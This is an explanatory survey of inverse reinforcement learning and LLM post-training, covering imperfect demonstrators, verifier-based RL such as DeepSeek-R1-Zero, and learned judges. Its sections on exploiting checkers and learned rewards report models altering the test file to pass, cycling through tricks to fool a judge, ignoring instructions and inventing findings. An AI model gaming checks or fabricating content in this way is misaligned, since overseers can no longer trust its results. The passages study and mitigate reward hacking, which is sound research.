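The second experiment used arithmetic questions that each require a chain of one to five tool calls. The five tools add, subtract, multiply, divide and raise to a power. Each of five artificial demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the other four. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on 2,000 such questions to score answers. They then measured how often it scored a fully correct answer above one with a single wrong tool name.

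On average across different numbers of demonstrators, the feasible-set method chose correctly 70.2% of the time and maximum entropy 32.3%. A constant reward would get 50%, so the maximum-entropy model had learned a reward that favors mistakes. For any given tool, most demonstrators in the data write "unknown" where that tool belongs.

The comparison favours the new feasible-set method because only it received a baseline answer, with every tool name replaced by "unknown". This gave the learner direct evidence that "unknown" was bad. The method already scored 63.7% with one demonstrator and rose to 75.2% with five, so the wider coverage from more demonstrators explains only part of its lead.

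Kim and colleagues also constructed cases in which the older approaches fail no matter how good the best demonstrator is. In one, a person presses the right button 99% of the time and many others always press the wrong one. If the learner gives the others a fixed β above zero and there are enough of them, it will infer that the wrong button is better. With the feasible-set method, an ε of 0.01 for the good demonstrator means that the wrong button can be better by at most about 0.01, however many people press it. They constructed a similar failure for ranking methods, in which repeated comparisons involving a mediocre option outweigh the evidence for the best one.

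### Estimating each demonstrator's skill

Beliaev and Pedarsani's method, IRLEED, doesn't require anyone to say how good the demonstrators are. It estimates a reward that everyone shares, along with two kinds of error for each person. The first is measured by the person's β, and the second is a bias, the difference between the reward they act on and the shared one. Carla would have a high β and a bias against the second shortcut.

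The method learns by matching each person's behaviour, and people with a higher β have more influence on the shared reward. In tests on small grids with five simulated demonstrators, the resulting policies earned 30.3% more on average than those from ordinary maximum entropy. The advantage was largest when the demonstrators were reliable but biased.

Some learned policies also beat the best demonstrator. In *Lunar Lander*, with three biased and erratic demonstrators, IRLEED earned 28% more reward than the best of them, while IQ-Learn, the method it builds on, earned 32% less. With three good demonstrators, the offline versions of the two methods performed about equally well.

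The data alone can't separate the shared reward from the demonstrators' biases, because a model could set the shared reward to zero and explain everyone's behaviour by individual biases. Beliaev and Pedarsani discourage this by penalising large biases, but they don't guarantee that their method finds the true reward.

The penalty works best when different people's biases cancel out. In the grid tests, the researchers drew the biases at random from a distribution centred on zero. The twenty couriers are a harder case because nineteen of them make the same mistake at each junction. The learner needs a large bias for only one courier if it treats the mistake as part of the shared reward, but for nineteen if it treats it as a mistake. Kim and colleagues didn't compare their method with IRLEED. Their maximum-entropy learner used β = 1 for everyone and had no biases, so the results don't show whether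 declared limits work better than estimated skill.

### Adding weaker demonstrators to an expert

Weaker demonstrators can also be useful when an expert is available. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a racing team that has recordings of professionals, test drivers and young trainees. The paper assumes that one demonstrator is known to be optimal and that each of the others falls short by no more than a known amount.

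The weaker drivers help show how bad the expert's unchosen actions are. If a driver makes only one decision, the professional brakes late, and a trainee who always brakes early earns at most 0.1 less reward, then braking early is at most 0.1 worse than braking late. From the professional alone, the learner would know only that braking early is no better.

A weaker demonstrator is most informative when they act differently from the expert but do almost as well. A trainee who copies the professional adds no information. If the trainee brakes early only 10% of the time and the limit is still 0.1, braking early could be as much as 1 worse, because the trainee rarely does it.

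Poiani and colleagues prove that learning the narrower set never takes less data than learning the set for the expert alone, and can take much more when weaker demonstrators rarely take some actions. The expert's demonstrations rule out the opposite reward that remained possible in the courier example, because the expert would have to be optimal under it too. Rewards that make every action equally good still fit.

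### How much data IRL needs when an expert is available

With an expert, the amount of data depends on what the learner can observe. In the simplest case, it can ask a simulator about any state and action, and can ask the expert what to do in any state. Metelli and colleagues proved the first lower limit on the number of samples needed to learn the feasible set in this case. For tasks with H steps, S states and A actions, and a required accuracy of ε, it grows roughly as

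H³ × S² × A / ε²

when S is large. Here ε is the allowed error in the estimated rewards, not a demonstrator's shortfall. Sampling every state and action equally often matches this limit apart from logarithmic factors, so a more elaborate sampling strategy can't do much better in the worst case.

A fixed log is harder to learn from because it may leave out some actions. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) proves that the full feasible set can then be impossible to learn. In *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024) avoid this problem by measuring errors only along the paths of a chosen policy that the log covers well enough.

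The actions in the log can come from anyone, even someone acting at random, if each step also records what the expert would do in that state. The expert only needs to mark whether they might take the logged action. These labels supply the information about preferences that random actions lack.

Their algorithm estimates the transitions and the expert's choices, then applies the same pessimism as offline RL to the rewards. For high accuracy, the number of recorded episodes it needs grows as

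H⁴ × S × C\* × log N / ε²

C\* measures how well the logged data covers the chosen policy. The factor log N reflects how many different rewards the learner estimates at once. Without it, the formula resembles those for offline RL. In the worst case, log N is roughly as large as the number of states, so a task with 100 states could need about 100 times as much data. If the learner considers only 1,000 possible rewards, log N is at most about 7.

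When the log consists entirely of the expert's own trajectories, C\* is 1 and the amount of data required falls by a further factor of H, but the guarantee covers only the expert's usual paths. Zhao and colleagues conclude that in this sense IRL is not much harder than ordinary RL. Their result concerns the data needed to estimate the set of rewards accurately, and even a perfect estimate of that set contains the zero reward.

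## Language models taught by an answer checker or by demonstrations

Developers use two methods to teach language models to reason, and these correspond to RL and IRL. In the first, a model writes its own answers and a checking program scores each one, so the model observes its rewards. In the second, the model has only demonstrations, which are good answers written by people or stronger models, and it has to infer a reward from them.

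Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe text generation as a Markov decision process. The state is the text so far, and each action adds the next *token*, a word or part of a word. The learner therefore knows every transition exactly, as classical IRL requires, and lacks only the reward. They list the lack of reward signals outside mathematics and coding as one of the main obstacles to using RL for more tasks.

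### Learning from an answer checker

The model writes several answers to each question, and the checker gives each a reward of 1 or 0. For mathematics, the checker compares the final answer with a known one. For code, it runs tests. GRPO, the algorithm from the experiments with random rewards, then makes above-average answers more likely and the others less likely. The size of each change depends on the answer's *advantage*:

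advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose 2 of 16 answers are correct. The average reward is 0.125. Subtracting it from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct answer an advantage of about 2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4. The model can learn from these advantages without being shown a correct line of reasoning.

If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, they all get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from that question. A model that solves a problem 15% of the time will produce at least one correct answer in 93% of groups of 16. That share falls to 15% at a success rate of 1%, and to 1.6% at a success rate of 0.1%.

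The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeek-R1*. They started from a model that had learned only to predict text. In each of 10,400 training steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, so it wrote more than 5 million answers during training. It received one reward for a correct answer and another for using the required format. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with numerical answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised this to 86.7%.

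During training, the answers grew longer and the model began to check and revise its work. The reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, which the reward did not penalize. Guo and colleagues point out that the original model had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code. It could therefore produce plausible solutions for RL to select from, unlike an agent that acts at random.

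*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applied the same approach to a model with a trillion parameters, again without any human-written reasoning.

| After this stage | AIME 2024 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First round of RL | 89.1% | 84.2% |
| Copying selected answers | 92.3% | 88.1% |
| Second round of RL | 93.5% | 92.5% |

For the middle stage, the researchers went back to the original model and trained it to copy the shortest correct answers from the first round, with redundant steps removed. This is behavioural cloning on a log filtered by the checker, like keeping only the corridor runs that reach the goal in three moves.

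### Problems that a checker can't score or a model can't solve

Guo and colleagues left mathematical proofs out of their training data because it is hard to tell whether a proof is correct. If a proof is written in a formal language, a computer can check every step. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that proves whether code meets its specification. The model's average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581, so training can work even when the model starts with almost no success. Later in training, the model kept improving on the training tasks but not on the held-out ones.

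When a model never solves a problem, another option is to work backwards from the correct answer. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) trains a second model to write the reasoning given the correct answer, and the first model learns by copying this reasoning. After RL had stopped helping, this method recovered a substantial part of the performance on the hardest problems.

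Many tasks have better and worse answers but no exact test to tell them apart. For these tasks, a language model can score each answer against a list of criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) concludes that training is robust to errors in such scores, but it doesn't identify which errors are harmful.

### Inferring a reward from expert answers

The simplest way to use expert answers is *supervised fine-tuning*, which is behavioural cloning for language models. Its weakness here is that an expert's answer usually leaves out the reasoning. Many lines of reasoning could lead to the same answer, and a program can't add up all their probabilities.

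Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, infer a reward instead. They use a model of choice in which the probability of answer a to question q is

P(a | q) ∝ P₀(a | q) × exp(r(q, a) / λ)

P₀ is the original language model, r is the unknown reward, and λ sets the penalty for moving away from the original model. The factor 1/λ plays the same role as the rationality parameter β. As with the taxi drivers, the learner maximizes the probability of the expert answers by raising the reward for whatever is more common in them than in the model's own answers.

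In practice, the reward comes from a *judge*, which is also a language model:

1. The model writes its reasoning and an answer.
2. The judge compares this answer with the expert's, without seeing the reasoning. It either picks the one it identifies as the expert's or declares a tie.
3. The judge earns 1 for picking the expert's answer and, on the mathematical tasks, 0.55 for a tie.
4. The model earns 1 if the judge picks its answer by mistake and 0.6 for a tie.
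5. RL updates both, and the process repeats.

With these rewards, the judge does better by declaring a tie whenever its chance of being right is below 55%. Without ties, it would have to guess once the answers became equally good, and the model would receive random rewards.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on poetry writing, mathematics problems from DeepMath, and Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. The poetry score is how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to a published one. Model sizes are in billions of parameters.

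| Task and model size | Before training | Copying | Learned judge | True checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5 | 29.6% | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 3 | 39.4% | 39.0% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| DeepMath, 7 | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7 | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | none exists |

The learned judge beat copying on every task. It came within 3.3 points of the true checker on Countdown but fell 7 to 10 points short on DeepMath, probably because simple arithmetic is enough to check a Countdown answer, while judging a DeepMath answer often means solving the problem. Training with the judge also took more steps, and each step took 15% to 32% longer.

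Much of the judge-trained model's advantage over the copying model comes from reasoning. On Countdown, the judge-trained model scored 33.1% when limited to 256 tokens and 61.3% with 4,096. The copying model scored 40.7% however many tokens it could use. Training the copying model on expert answers with added reasoning didn't close the gap. When the untrained model wrote that reasoning, the copying model's score on Countdown fell to 12.5%.

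The judge is also useful after training. When the largest model wrote 16 answers to each DeepMath problem and the judge chose between them in a knockout tournament, accuracy rose from 57.8% to 68.4%.

### When a learned judge matches the checker

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate model as the judge, so that the judge can be larger than the model being trained. The judge is given one answer at a time, and the reward is its estimate of the probability that the answer came from the reference set.

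They tested three tasks that have a true checker, but used it only to measure the results. The first was multiplying four-digit numbers. The second, Countdown-Code, was a version of Countdown in which the model edits a Python file. The third was working out a molecule's chemical formula from a line of text describing its structure.

| Task | Copying | Smaller judge | Larger judge | True checker |
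|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.5% | 86.1% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| Countdown-Code | 44.9% | 71.8% | 87.8% | 85.8% |
| Chemical formulas | 94.5% | 77.3% | 81.6% | 67.9% |

On the first two tasks, the larger judge's lead over the checker is within the margin of error, and the researchers trained with the judge for longer. The lead is clear on chemical formulas. Bou and colleagues suggest this is because a checker gives the same reward to every wrong answer, while the judge can give a higher score to a wrong answer that is nearly right. The model can then learn from a question even when all its answers are wrong.

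Copying did best on chemical formulas and failed almost completely at multiplication. The model can apparently learn to write a formula without much reasoning, but it can't learn to write an eight-digit product that way. An inferred reward is therefore most useful when an answer depends on intermediate steps that the demonstrations leave out.

It also depends on a judge that can recognise correct answers. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a model to fix bugs using only a judge that compared its corrections with human ones. The model learned to make small changes, as people do, but didn't fix more bugs. They explain that the size of a change is visible in the demonstrations, while its correctness is only implicit. The judge started as a copy of the model it was training, so a larger judge might have done better.

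### Other ways to obtain a reward

Sun and van der Schaar classify methods by the information available to the learner. They use *learning from demonstrations* to mean methods that combine a record of behaviour with a known reward. For example, the game-playing program AlphaStar started from human games and then improved by playing to win.

Preference-based methods include T-REX and *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people choose the better of two answers and a network learns to predict their choices. These methods suit qualities such as helpfulness, which are hard to define but easier to compare.

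Most of these rewards score only the finished answer. *rePIRL* (2026) uses IRL to learn a reward for each reasoning step, which can show where a solution goes wrong.

### How models exploit a checker

A model can earn a high reward from a flawed checker without doing the task. In Countdown-Code, the model returns both its solution and the file that tests it, so it can pass by changing the test. Damani and colleagues trained a model to copy demonstrations, then used RL with this checker. In every version, the final model changed the test in more than 96% of cases.

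They then multiplied the checker's reward by the judge's estimate of how likely the answer was to have come from the demonstrations. The rate of cheating fell to 1%, and the share of puzzles solved honestly rose from 20% to 60%, even though 10% of the demonstrations contained cheating.

The reason is that the judge responds to differences in frequency. For any type of answer, an ideal judge's estimate is

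share of demonstrations / (share of demonstrations + share of the model's answers)

Suppose 90% of the model's answers cheat, compared with 10% of the demonstrations. If the judge's score depends only on whether an answer cheats, a cheating answer scores 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 10% and an honest one scores 90%. The reward for cheating therefore falls as cheating becomes more common. In the experiment, cheating rose early in training and then fell back to almost zero.

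Even an accurate checker covers only part of what people want. In the bug-fixing experiment, the model trained with tests alone rewrote whole programs despite instructions not to. Adding the judge kept the changes small without reducing accuracy.

### How models exploit a learned reward

A learned reward can be easier to exploit. Guo and colleagues avoided learned rewards for reasoning tasks because they had found that models exploit them in long training runs. They later used human preferences to train the full DeepSeek-R1, but only in the last 400 steps.

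Bou and colleagues trained a model to write abstracts of research papers, rewarding it when a fixed judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, mistook its abstract for a real one. They told Haiku in its prompt that the real abstracts were biomedical. The reward rose steadily, but 125 of the final 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. With a judge that continued to learn, almost all the abstracts were biomedical and their topics remained varied.

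Cai and colleagues found that, as training continued, the model cycled through a set of tricks for fooling the judge, reusing old ones once the judge no longer detected them. They solved this by drawing half of the judge's training examples from earlier answers. Without the earlier answers, the smallest model's accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the same as with copying.

The judge may also rely on superficial differences. When Damani and colleagues gave it full stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the length of the model's stories repeatedly rose and fell during training. Giving the judge short descriptions of plot, style and tone instead made training more stable.

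A judge that learns to recognise expert answers doesn't check whether an answer is true. In another test, Bou and colleagues trained a model to write abstracts for medical research grants from their titles alone. People with or studying for a biomedical PhD mistook the real abstract for the generated one 55% of the time, slightly more often than chance. But the generated abstracts cited preliminary findings, which the model must have invented because it had no research results.

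### Why the demonstrations must be better than the model's answers

The judge's formula also implies that demonstrations worse than the model can lower the model's accuracy. Suppose 60% of the demonstrations are correct and the model is already right 80% of the time. An ideal judge that considers only correctness scores a correct answer at 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.8), or about 43%, and a wrong answer at 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2), or about 67%. Wrong answers get the higher reward, so training pushes the model's accuracy down towards 60%.

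Training a language model on demonstrations has the same limit as Abbeel and Ng's method, because both aim to match the demonstrator. An answer checker doesn't have this limit, since it gives a correct answer the same reward however rarely experts find it.

The mathematical tests avoided this problem by using correct reference answers. For Countdown, Cai and colleagues had GPT-5 write the solutions and discarded the puzzles it couldn't solve. The results therefore don't show how well these judges learn from experts who are often wrong. In the tool-use test with partial experts, maximum-entropy IRL learned to prefer mistakes that most of the demonstrators made, and these judges could do the same.

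Damani and colleagues multiply the checker's reward by the judge's, so if the checker is accurate, a wrong answer earns zero however closely it resembles the demonstrations. The judge then affects only the choice between correct answers.
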